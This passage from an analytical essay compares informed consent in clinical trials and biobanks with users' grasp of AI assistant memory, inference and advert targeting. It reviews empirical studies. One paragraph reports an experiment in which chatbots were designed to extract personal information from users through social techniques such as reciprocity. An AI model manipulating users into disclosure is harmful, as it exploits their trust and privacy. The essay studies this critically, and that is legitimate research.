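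Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, gave partial credit for "unsure" answers in mock vaccine studies, and participants could keep the information open in another tab while they answered. Pregnant women averaged 82 and other adults 85. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, gave no credit for "unsure" in a real cancer trial. The two studies' scores cannot be compared directly, even though both used versions of the same questionnaire.

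Faisal and colleagues rated the instruments against a standard checklist for reliability (whether a test gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Only three rated high. In the first, an interviewer reads questions aloud in the participant's own language, which suits people who cannot read, but its developers had tested it mainly in The Gambia. In the second, a researcher scores a recording of the consent conversation. The third is a checklist for observing such conversations, and its developer tested it on scripted scenes with actors.

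QuIC did much worse. Faisal and colleagues rate the evidence for it as low in their comparison of instruments, although their conclusion calls it moderate. Its developers had tested it on small samples and had not examined several of the properties on the checklist. So nobody has shown that QuIC works well, but these gaps don't show that it works badly. QuIC is probably popular partly because it takes about seven minutes, while scoring a recorded conversation takes nearly an hour.

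The studies also differ in what they measure as understanding. Faisal and colleagues found that researchers used the word for knowledge, recall, perception and even satisfaction. The 2017 paper *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving ‘understanding’ in informed consent* had already argued that the lack of an agreed definition made studies hard to compare.

The other difficulty is that researchers test people at different times, some within minutes of their agreeing and others months or years later. A late test mostly measures memory, and Faisal and colleagues point out that it cannot show what people understood when they consented. Only twelve of the 148 studies tested people before they gave consent, when researchers could still correct misunderstandings.

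These problems bias the results in different directions. Multiple-choice questions make understanding look better than it is because people can guess, while late tests make it look worse than it was when people consented. Tam and colleagues found no link between the quality of a study's evaluation and its results. That is only partly reassuring, because they scored things like how clearly the researchers had described the questionnaire, not whether it worked. Their averages are good enough to show that misunderstanding is common, but a difference of a few points between two rows of the table means little.

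### Feeling informed

Participants may honestly say that everything was clear and still be wrong about what they signed. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina in which 51.4% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high. When tested, only 14.3% showed a high level of knowledge, and 27.6% showed a low level. Most of the patients said they had read the whole form.

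In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026), 334 American adults each read one of three versions of a consent form and imagined being a patient invited to join a stroke prevention trial. Afterwards, 95.2% felt well or very well informed, and on average they got 71.4% of fourteen questions right. The first figure is a share of people and the second an average score, so subtracting one from the other would not be meaningful.

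Readers of the best version scored almost 14 percentage points higher than readers of the worst, but between 93% and 96% of people felt informed whichever version they had read. Asking only whether people felt informed would have missed this large difference in what they knew. The participants were healthy, had nothing at stake and could not ask anyone questions, so real patients might judge how well informed they are differently.

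People's sense of how well they understood a medical procedure is some evidence of how well they actually understood it. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 adults in Romania an online description of a medical procedure and eight questions about it. People who thought they had understood more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The relationship might have looked stronger if the test had been harder, because the average score was already 6.8 out of 8. Even so, with a correlation of 0.35, many people could be confident that they understood and be wrong.

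Brandberg and colleagues sent questionnaires to men in Sweden who had just chosen whether to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer, and 80 replied. More than 80% understood the aim of the trial and knew that treatment would be assigned at random, but only 12% answered correctly about the trial's additional risks and discomforts. The men were still mostly satisfied with the information, although about half wanted more and none wanted less.

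Some participants may have answered incorrectly because the questionnaire was ambiguous. Fewer than 40% gave the expected answer when asked whether the treatments in the trial were standard. Surgery was experimental but radiotherapy was the usual treatment, so a man who answered "standard" was partly right. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for the result on risks.

Some participants miss details about what will happen later, out of their sight. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare* describes patients at a Canadian hospital who had given samples to a biobank. Although 78% felt that the consent discussion had given them enough understanding, only 20% remembered hearing that drug companies might use their samples for profit. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* describes surveys in the Netherlands and Germany that tested patients' understanding of broad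 consent to research with their medical data and samples. Only 59% of the Dutch patients and 32% of the German ones knew whether outside researchers might use their data and samples.

The gap probably exists because people judge an explanation by the parts they heard. A participant can tell whether the doctor was patient and used familiar words, but she cannot easily notice that she missed a fact. Asking "Do you understand?" is therefore a weak check, since the people who most need help may sincerely answer yes.

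### How much understanding is enough

These scores alone don't show whether a person's consent was valid, because that depends on which facts she has to understand. Unusually, Beskow and Weinfurt asked experts to choose those facts and then showed them the consequences of their choices.

Over three rounds of questions, a panel of ethicists, biobank staff and research participants agreed on what a person must understand before her consent to a biobank counts as valid. In a national survey, about a third of people failed a quiz based on the panel's list. Beskow and Weinfurt showed the panel these results and asked what should happen to people who still gave wrong answers. On several points that at least 70% of the panel had called essential, more than 30% now said that such people should be allowed to enrol anyway, a change that one participant on the panel described as backing down.

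Some of the experts thought the data had usefully made their expectations more realistic. Their first list of essential facts may have been too long, since it is easy to call a fact essential when nobody has to be turned away for missing it. But the results also gave them a practical reason to lower the standard, and that reason has no bearing on what consent requires. About half of the panel were interviewed, and more than three-quarters of them still wanted some minimum level of understanding. Most wanted a low minimum for biobanks because the risks are small and other safeguards exist, such as ethics committees.

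The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007) that comprehension is an ethical aspiration, which the usual view mistakes for a minimum standard. In his view, researchers must disclose the facts and obtain voluntary agreement, and they should hope that participants understand, but understanding isn't required. He says that requiring it would stop many ethical trials. He limits the argument to trials that an ethics committee has approved and that are likely to do each participant more good than harm. Someone who joins such a trial without grasping its risks is still protected, because others have checked that it is good for her.

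Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a trial of two established treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that benefit only the research. Participants in the few trials that fit are right to think the treatment is meant for their benefit, so they are not making the mistake that Sreenivasan set out to excuse.

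He also asks why an ignorant "yes" should count for less when everyone accepts an ignorant "no". Bromwich answers that a person who refuses in ignorance may miss a benefit but isn't wronged, whereas a person who agrees allows something that would otherwise violate her rights.

Yet Bromwich accepts part of his argument, that researchers have to disclose more than participants have to understand. Withholding facts gives the researcher unfair control over the decision, but a participant who heard the facts and forgot a few may still have made her own choice. Bromwich notes that a person can sell a laptop without knowing what the buyer will do with it. She thinks it is still an open question how much more than this a participant in medical research has to understand.

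So a low score in the table above does not prove that consent failed. That depends on whether the missing fact was part of what the person agreed to, as "this is research" surely is, or a detail she could have looked up. Sreenivasan's argument, which requires the least of participants, also depends on an independent committee having judged the trial to be good for them. If nobody outside a company has made that judgment about a memory feature, his argument does not apply to Joan's ignorance of the feature.

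### Forgetting

Even people who understood may not remember for long. Huttner, von Dach and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent*, followed up people involved in an antibiotic trial at a Geneva hospital. Staff had spent about 24 minutes on average explaining the trial. Thirty days later, 68% knew that they, or the relative they had consented for, were taking part. Only 28% remembered the trial's purpose, and only 8% remembered its risks.

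Age and illness probably do not fully explain the patients' poor recall. The patients had a median age of 83 and had been seriously ill, but relatives who had signed for patients unable to decide did not do much better. Of these relatives, 64% knew about the trial, 36% remembered its purpose and 9% remembered its risks. People given longer explanations did not remember more either, though staff may have spent more time with those who found the trial hardest to follow.

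Other studies found that some people forget which options they chose. *Broad consent in the emergency department* compared the consent forms of 225 patients in Germany with their answers when asked soon afterwards what they had agreed to. Depending on the item, 10% to 16% of answers did not match the form, mostly because patients had forgotten giving a permission. *When screening and diagnosis converge* reports on interviews with participants in the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British study that read people's entire DNA. Many struggled to recall whether they had asked to hear about health risks unrelated to the reason for their test.

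Consent to something that is over remains valid even if the person later forgets what they were told. A patient who agreed to an operation after a good explanation still consented to it, although they cannot describe its risks a year later. If valid consent required people to remember this information, almost any agreement would lapse within months.

Forgetting matters more when the permission continues, as with a biobank, because a person who has forgotten it cannot reconsider it. But according to *The research relationship*, members of UK Biobank focus groups did not regard the details of their original consent as significant. They wanted the biobank to have access to their medical records without asking again, and they expected it to take responsibility for using them ethically. People willing to come and talk about the project probably trusted it more than most, but their attitude is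 coherent, because they had decided to rely on the institution and still remembered that decision.

Some research participants forget the agreement altogether. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes an American study of genetic research in which 25% of participants did not recall signing a consent form and 54% could not correctly say who they had allowed to receive their data. In a Swedish biobank, only 31.6% of participants knew they could withdraw.

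## Do users understand memory and profiling when they click "agree"?

The biobank participants who forgot what they had agreed to had at least received an explanation before agreeing. Online, people can skip the explanation and still agree. Years before AI assistants had memory, researchers measured how often people do this.

### Agreeing without reading

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the students came from a large communication class at a university in the eastern United States. The researchers told them that the university was working with NameDrop and that they would evaluate the site before its launch. On the sign-up page, 74% of the students chose a "quick join" option that accepted the privacy policy without opening it.

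The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy. An average adult would need about half an hour to read it, so they had time for roughly 4% of it. All the students then spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. IBTimes UK reported that 98% of the students missed a clause in the terms that assigned each user's first-born child to the company.

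The students had some good reasons not to read. Their university seemed to vouch for the site, little depended on joining it, and no court would have enforced the clause. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what people would give up for a social network. It is better evidence of what the students learned from the policy, because the 74% who didn't open it learned nothing from it, even if everyone else understood it.

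Older people behaved much the same way. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a later version of the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over. York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 77.6% of them agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4% accepted terms that required giving up a kidney or another body part.

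Obar argues in ProMarket that companies share the blame, because buttons of this kind rush people past the documents and into the parts of the site that make money. This is a problem for the view that a fair opportunity to understand is enough for valid consent, because a provider that designs its sign-up page to hurry people past the explanation can hardly claim to have given them that opportunity.

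Users of AI assistants report similar habits. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an assistant at least once a month. The invitation did not mention privacy, so the survey should not have attracted mainly people who worry about it. Only 23.7% said they had read an assistant's privacy policy or terms of use. About 13% had not read them but had learned from blogs or forums how the companies handle personal data. More than 60% had done neither. The true share of readers may be even lower, since the NameDrop students who "read" the policy spent about a minute on it.

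Reading all the policies that cover a user's chats would take a long time. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared six companies and found that OpenAI governed its use of people's chats through at least six separate policies. All six companies trained their models on users' chats by default.

### What users think memory is

People can also learn about memory by using an assistant. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, to find out what they had learned about ChatGPT's memory.

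Some interviewees thought memory lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought ChatGPT added their chats to its training data, which worried one of them. A third group, often people with some technical background, described a system that picks out or summarises important points and stores them separately, which is close to how saved memories work. Many said they didn't know, and one AI researcher had never used the feature.

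The riskiest mistake is probably believing that memory ends with the conversation, because people who expect the assistant to forget may tell it more. Some interviewees started a new chat to reset the assistant. If memory is on, a new chat hides the old conversation but doesn't delete the stored notes. People who confuse memory with training are more likely to be too cautious about memory, although their worry about training is reasonable.

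Interviews with eighteen young users cannot show how common each belief is. Many of the users also used other assistants, and the interviewers noticed that they mixed up different kinds of memory, so some may have been correctly describing a product that does forget. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) states that most users assume what they disclose stays within one chat, but it takes this claim from earlier research.

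Some people make the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which people expected a chatbot to remember earlier sessions when it could not. One person asked it to repeat an instruction from a previous session, and the chatbot replied that it kept nothing between sessions. Both mistakes are easy to make because the products have changed. Someone who correctly learned a few years ago that chatbots forget everything between conversations could now be wrong.

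Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. This matters for consent because they had the wrong expectations even though they already used the assistant. The interviewees also believed ChatGPT's memory was accurate, which may be a mistake, since some of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined had little or no support in what the user had said.

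### What users think an assistant can work out

Zhang's interviewees knew that ChatGPT could infer things about them. One was certain that it could tell his profession from his questions, and another compared being profiled in this way to "running naked". But people are much better at recognizing that an assistant makes inferences than at knowing which ones it can make.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 adults in the United States to read four short, artificially generated comments and rate how likely an AI system was to infer each of eight traits, including age, income and occupation. Each comment gave away one trait. In one, the writer says that after turning 30 they got more respect for driving people around, which suggests they are a taxi driver.

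The respondents spotted the right trait 48% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five ratings counted as a yes. Only 8% spotted the trait in all four comments and 14% missed it in all four, compared with about 3% and 13% for random guessing. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). They also often chose traits that the comment did not reveal, so general suspicion did not help them much.

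Wang and colleagues then told the respondents which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it to hide that trait. Only 28% of their rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. One person changed the taxi driver's "driving them around" to giving people rides, which still pointed to a driver. People might do better with their own messages, since they know which facts they want to hide. But the survey had told respondents to look for clues, and nobody tells Joan to do that when she asks for a recipe.

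In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool, the Reflective Layer, that used OpenAI's models to draw inferences from parts of up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States, 15 of whom used such systems every day, tried it on their own conversations. Each rated about a dozen inferences, half of them picked by the participant and half marked by the tool as most sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

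On the whole, the users were curious and comfortable, with an average comfort rating of about 4 out of 5. They judged 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and 15 wondered how the system could have known something. When the tool suggested that one woman might be socially isolated, she didn't dispute it, but she had not expected her earlier conversations to reveal it.

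Users were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 inferences they rated both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort score of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 they rated intrusive but unsurprising. The samples are small, and people may expect the inferences they mind least. Still, the gap suggests that telling people in advance what a system can infer may matter to them even if the system behaves the same way.

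The comfort ratings suggest that many of these users would have agreed to most of the inferences if asked. But they could not consider those inferences when they accepted the terms, and a good guess about what a person would have said is not permission. One user said they had deliberately "signed away that violation" because help with writing emails mattered more to them than the loss of privacy. An adult can reasonably make that trade, but it is hard for them to judge how much privacy they are giving up without knowing what the system can infer.

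Most of the users also distinguished between what they had told ChatGPT about themselves and text they had given it for a task. One had pasted in a job advertisement, and ChatGPT treated a detail from it as a fact about the user. Another had asked for ideas for a course on acting for business, and ChatGPT recorded an interest in acting. Most did not think that typing something into ChatGPT gave it permission to draw a lasting conclusion from it.

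The study has two main limitations. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT itself might not have drawn or kept them. People who would dread seeing such a list were also unlikely to volunteer, so users in general may be less comfortable than the participants were.

Malki and colleagues asked their 211 respondents about specific practices, some real and some hypothetical.

| What happens to the chats | Had heard of it | Thought it possible | Rated concern 4 or 5 out of 5 |
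|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on them | 75.8% | 99.1% | 9.0% |
| The company's staff read them | 39.8% | 91.0% | 25.2% |
| Someone sells health insights from them to advertisers | 39.3% | 91.9% | 51.7% |
| Someone sells financial predictions from them to credit agencies | 19.9% | 79.6% | 59.2% |

In these four cases, the least-known practices worried people most. This pattern did not hold across the whole survey, since about half had heard of hackers leaking chats and 63% rated their concern about that at 4 or 5. Once respondents read about these practices, they found nearly all of them believable, but most had never heard of the ones that involve profiling. Consent given before they learned of those practices could not have taken them into account.

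### What users tell it

Many people consider their chatbot conversations sensitive but share a good deal anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but people's behaviour did not match their concern.

Some users do protect themselves. Zhang's interviewees left out bank details and unpublished work, deleted identifying details before pasting text, or refused to use memory at all. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 31% had deleted their chat history and 27% had removed sensitive information from a message. On average, respondents had taken only 1.4 of the eight protective steps the survey listed.

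Most of the respondents who knew they could stop a provider training its models on their chats had not done so, and many respondents misunderstood the setting. Only 29% had known about it, and 7% had used it. When Malki and colleagues showed everyone a mock-up of the setting, 54% correctly said that it would affect only future training. Another 36% thought it would also remove what the model had already learned from them, and 10% thought it would do nothing.

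A user's caution can also wear off. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people, aged 18 to 44, who used companion apps such as Replika, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Many began with basic facts and shared more as the companion came to seem more human. They said its memory of past conversations helped make the relationship feel real. Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much.

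The same people tended to be more careful with general assistants. One called ChatGPT "the very intelligent box that I put information into" and said the companion felt more like a person. General assistants now have memory too, so this difference may shrink, but the interviews cannot show whether it has.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that people say more to a sociable chatbot. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to talk to ordinary chatbots or to ones designed to extract personal information. The latter collected more of it, and the most effective ones used social techniques such as reciprocity, in which one side shares or gives something and the other feels moved to do the same. People also saw little privacy risk in these sociable chatbots. Ordinary providers don't design their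 assistants to extract personal information, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

Understanding the technology may not change how it feels to use it. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. Nine described their companions as romantic partners. The women had set up the memory and the timers that woke the companion, and they understood how these worked, but they still felt that the companion made choices of its own. People who build their own companions are unusual, but a better explanation would help them least because they already know how the companion works.

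So Joan could understand the memory feature perfectly on the first day and still not know what she was agreeing to. A trial's plan lists in advance the samples and records researchers will collect, but what an assistant collects depends largely on what she chooses to tell it, and she may tell it far more in a year than she can imagine when she agrees.

### Does the medical evidence carry over?

Participants in clinical trials get an explanation, time to consider it and staff who can answer questions, and an ethics committee reviews the trial, yet many still misunderstand what they have joined. A user who clicks "agree" gets much less help, so she probably understands even less.

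The 103 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed show that large gaps in understanding remain after a formal consent process. The NameDrop experiments and Malki and colleagues' survey show that most people who agree online do so with little or no explanation. The evidence that extra help improves understanding is more mixed. A better form raised scores in Emanuel and colleagues' trial, but the Geneva patients who received longer explanations did not remember more.

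The argument also assumes that an assistant's memory is at least as hard to understand as a trial, and that users are no better able than patients to understand what they are agreeing to. There is much less evidence for these assumptions, and they are open to several objections.

Memory is a more familiar idea than randomisation. People know what it is like to be remembered, but few have had a doctor choose their treatment by chance. In Tam and colleagues' results, many more participants understood that they could withdraw than understood randomisation, so the difficulty of the idea matters. If someone asked Joan whether the assistant keeps what she tells it, she might well do better than a patient asked about a placebo.

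Joan would probably do worse on what the assistant can infer, since Wang's respondents did little better than chance. She also has no reason to ask what a word as familiar as "remember" means, whereas a patient who hears "placebo" for the first time knows to ask.

Another objection is that patients, unlike Joan, are often ill and frightened when they consent. Illness probably explains only part of the gaps in understanding, since the healthy adults in Emanuel and colleagues' study also got many questions wrong. Illness also gives people a strong reason to pay attention, whereas Joan wants to get back to her letter. The studies cited here do not show which effect is larger.

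A better objection is that users learn from experience. A trial participant may not find out which treatment she received until the trial is over, but Joan sees the assistant's answers every day and can open a page that lists some of what it remembers. Even if she understood little when she clicked "agree", she might understand a good deal after six months. If she then kept memory on, that decision would be better informed than her first agreement.

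There is little evidence so far that ordinary use teaches people how memory and profiling work. Wang and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI systems and how well they predicted inferences. Zhang's interviewees were unsure how memory worked regardless of how often they used it, and most of the people who were surprised by the Reflective Layer used such systems daily. None of these studies followed the same people over time, so some users may have learned a lot from a low starting point. But an assistant's answers show only the memories that visibly affect them, so users cannot learn about the others from those answers.

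A user could check her memories on the settings page. OpenAI's documentation about memory uses the phrase "You're in control" five times, according to Columbia Journalism Review. But one of Zhang's interviewees had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it. The memories also change. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* gives OpenAI's example of a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore, which the system rewrites in the past tense after the trip. The updates are useful, but a user who checked her memories in spring may find different ones in autumn.

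Providers may also have a reason to hide the conclusions that users would most want to check. Mikhail Parakhin, quoted in Willison (2025), says the team working on memory in Microsoft's Bing first planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but people reacted so badly to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" that the team hid them. The Reflective Layer shows that inspection can work, because people learned things about their own chats in a session of about 90 minutes, but they needed a tool that listed the inferences and linked each one to the messages behind it.

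The last objection is that users have less at stake than participants in clinical trials. If an assistant wrongly concludes that Joan likes Thai food, she gets a poor suggestion for lunch, while a participant who misunderstands a trial may suffer a serious side effect. This justifies requiring less understanding for trivial memories, but it does not show that users understand more than trial participants do. The objection is also weaker when the profile includes Joan's health or her family's debts.

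None of the studies cited here gave the same test to trial participants and to users of assistants. Their results can't be compared directly, because Tam and colleagues counted people who understood a trial they had joined, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch counted students who skipped a document, and Wang and colleagues tested people on comments they had not written. Users probably understand less than trial participants, but nobody has measured the difference.

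Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by randomly assigning people to accept the same memory feature either with a click or after a conversation like the ones used in trials. They would then ask both groups what the system stores, what it can infer and how to turn it off. If the conversation group did much better, the click would be a large part of the problem. If both groups did badly, especially on inference, the feature would be hard to understand, and a longer explanation would not be enough for informed consent.

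## Do users misjudge whose interests the assistant serves?

Joan could learn what her assistant stores, what it can infer and how to turn the profiling off, and still be wrong about its purpose. She might think the provider keeps notes on her only to give her better answers, when it also uses them to choose adverts. Researchers have studied a similar mistake in medicine for more than forty years. They call it therapeutic misconception, which occurs when participants in a study don't realise that it aims to produce general knowledge and is not designed around their care.

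### The original finding

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz described the misconception in psychiatric patients who had joined drug research. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) recount in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* that the patients could explain in theory what a placebo was, how randomisation worked and why researchers might hide who was getting which treatment, but went wrong when asked about their own treatment. One patient said, "I hope it isn't by chance", and thought each participant would probably get the medication they needed.

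That patient had heard of chance assignment, so the problem wasn't a missing fact. A participant who doesn't know about three extra blood tests can learn of them from one sentence, and the rest of her understanding stays the same. But a participant with a therapeutic misconception is wrong about the kind of activity she has joined, and that mistake shapes how she interprets new facts. If the researchers tell her about an extra scan, she may think they are looking after her more closely. If they tell her that the trial's rules limit her dose, she may assume the limit protects her, when its main purpose may be to make the results easier to interpret.

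Appelbaum later distinguished a participant's need to understand information from her need to recognise what it implies for her. Heynemann and colleagues point out that a clear explanation may fix a misunderstanding of the information while she still fails to recognise how it applies to her.

The mistake matters because the rules of a trial can put the participant at a disadvantage. In ordinary care, a doctor who thinks a drug isn't working can raise the dose, add another drug or try something else. In a trial, the rules may forbid all of these so that researchers can compare the groups fairly. A patient who thinks her doctor is still free to do whatever is best for her has not agreed to the trial as it is actually run.

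Patients who confuse research with care may have picked up the idea at the hospital. Heynemann and colleagues describe an audit of one American centre where doctors had asked permission to enrol patients who did not qualify for early trials. By far the most common reason the doctors gave was to let the patient benefit from the treatment. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, states in its guidelines that the best management for any cancer patient is in a clinical trial.

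### Misconception, misestimation and hope

Early cancer trials show how this mistake differs from expecting too much. In the traditional design, doctors give a new drug to three patients at a low dose, watch for serious side effects, and then give a higher dose to the next three. A patient's dose therefore depends on when she joined. If she believes her doctors chose it to suit her tumour, she has a therapeutic misconception.

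Suppose instead that she fully understands the design but thinks the drug has a 50% chance of shrinking her tumour. That estimate is far too high. In one large American programme of early trials, scans showed a response in about 12% of patients between 2000 and 2019. The bioethicists Sam Horng and Christine Grady call this mistake therapeutic misestimation, which means misjudging the likely benefit or harm of taking part without being confused about what research is for.

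A third patient might know that the chance is about 12% and hope to be one of the lucky ones. She hasn't misunderstood anything.

Horng and Grady hold that a misconception is always an ethical problem, because the patient is wrong about what kind of thing she agreed to, while the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and on the patient. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the risk that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. The same mistake would matter less to many other people, and even more to her if a standard treatment without that side effect were available.

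Other researchers dispute this division. Some treat misestimation as one kind of misconception, and Heynemann and colleagues use a single term for both in most of their paper. Sisk and Kodish place all these errors on a continuum of optimism. A sharp line is hard to draw when a patient can repeat the odds correctly but believes, for no good reason, that they don't apply to her. Like the psychiatric patient in 1982, she has failed to apply correct information to herself.

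The same distinction is useful for assistants. If Joan thinks the assistant's advice is right nineteen times out of twenty but it is right seventeen times, she has misestimated its accuracy. If she thinks her profile exists only to improve that advice, she has mistaken its purpose, and better accuracy statistics wouldn't correct that.

### How common the mistake is

Most studies have found therapeutic misconception to be common, but the figures depend heavily on what researchers count. Tam and colleagues, for example, applied the term to participants who did not understand that the treatment might fail, but many of them may have misjudged the odds without misunderstanding the purpose of the research. Specialists from several fields tried to agree on a definition in 2007 and concluded that its application would vary between trials.

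The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. *Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* (Reijula, Pietilä and colleagues, 2017) analysed questionnaires from 681 members of a Finnish patients' association. When asked, 94% agreed that the essential goal of clinical trials is to find better treatment for future patients. But only 22% disagreed that trials usually aim primarily to find the best medication for the participants, and the researchers marked the other 78% wrong.

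So one could report that either 6% or 78% of these patients misunderstood the purpose of trials, depending on the question used. At least seven in ten must have answered the first question correctly and the second incorrectly.

Reijula and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that nearly 80% thought trials were mainly for the participants' benefit, because the 78% includes everyone who answered "cannot say". Some of the others may have believed that a trial serves both groups, as the researchers suggest. The two questions use the words "essential" and "primarily", and a patient who thinks a trial has two important purposes could reasonably agree with both.

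Reijula and colleagues also gave each patient a misconception score based on twelve statements. Seven of these concern the patient's reasons or conditions for joining a trial, such as wanting closer monitoring than in ordinary care. A patient can want closer monitoring, and get it, without misunderstanding the trial, so the score partly measures motives.

The patients' misconception scores had almost no relationship with their general knowledge of trials (a correlation of 0.015). Patients who knew that trials are voluntary, need ethical approval and often have commercial funding were no less likely to have a high misconception score. This fits the idea that the misconception is different from ignorance. But the knowledge test was crude, and one of its nine items just asked whether patients knew what a clinical trial was. Only about a third of the people who received the questionnaire returned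 a usable one.

A better instrument now exists, with ten items and scores from 10 to 50, where higher scores show more misconception. Its developers validated it with 220 people in real trials. With such a score, researchers don't have to divide people into those who have the misconception and those who don't, and they can test whether anything reduces it.

### Teaching the difference

Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, used this scale to test a short lesson. They thought extra details about a trial would not help much because patients keep seeing it in terms of their own illness. So they tried to change how patients saw the whole activity before giving them any details, an approach they called "scientific reframing".

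They recruited patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, and asked each to consider an imaginary trial for their condition. All the patients watched a narrated presentation like an ordinary consent explanation. A randomly chosen group first watched a 12-minute slide show on why trials work as they do. It explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, that they cannot influence who gets which one, and that limits on doses and extra drugs protect the validity of the results. It also explained that all these features exist to improve the science, not the participants' care.

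Of the 154 patients who finished, those who saw the slide show had an average misconception score of 24.9, compared with 30.9 for the others. Christopher and colleagues describe this difference as equivalent to changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right. The slide show seemed to help patients at every level of education, though those with less education had higher misconception scores in both groups.

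The size of the effect is uncertain. The abstract gives the slide show group's average as 26.4, which would reduce the difference to 4.5 points. The researchers had chosen five points in advance as the smallest meaningful difference, so one of their figures meets that threshold and the other falls just short. Either way, the lesson reduced the misconception but much of it remained, since the lowest possible score is 10.

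Researchers had worried that patients who understood trials better would refuse to join them. In this study, about 52% of those who saw the slide show said they would join, compared with about 56% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Christopher and colleagues say their study was not large enough to settle the question.

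More reassuringly, people who would join and people who would not had almost the same misconception scores, 27.9 and 27.8. If the misconception were the main reason for saying yes, those who would join should have scored much higher. But nobody was going to receive an experimental drug, and a patient facing a real, frightening choice might rely more on the belief that the doctors had planned everything around her.

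### What else the provider uses the data for

An assistant's user can make a similar mistake only if the provider uses her data for something besides helping her. Such uses exist, and the clearest documents about them concern ChatGPT's adverts.

OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Only people on the free plan or Go, a cheaper paid plan, see them. OpenAI's help article *Ads in ChatGPT* explains what the company may use to choose an advert, which depends on the user's location, plan and settings.

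| Account and place | What can determine the advert |
|---|---|
| Free or Go, outside the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, with ad personalisation on | The current chat, general location and language, the user's reactions to earlier adverts, past chats and memory |
| The same accounts with ad personalisation off | The current chat, general location and language |
| Free or Go, in the EEA or Switzerland | The current chat and basic context such as general location |
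| Free, with the option of no adverts | No adverts, but fewer messages and fewer tools |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | No adverts |

The EEA is the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its third row may change, because OpenAI says only that personalised adverts are "not initially available" there. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy already provides for personalised adverts, expressly including the use of earlier chats, if the user consents. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users will get a choice before personalised adverts begin, and that those who decline will still see adverts based on the current topic.

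In much of the world, what ChatGPT remembers about a user can help select the adverts they see. Suppose Joan lives in the United States, uses the free plan and has ad personalisation on. In March she asks for help with an email about a quarrel with her manager. In June she asks about train times, and an advert for a job site appears below the answer. OpenAI's rules would allow ChatGPT's memory of the quarrel to help select that advert. They would not allow the job site to learn about the quarrel, because advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

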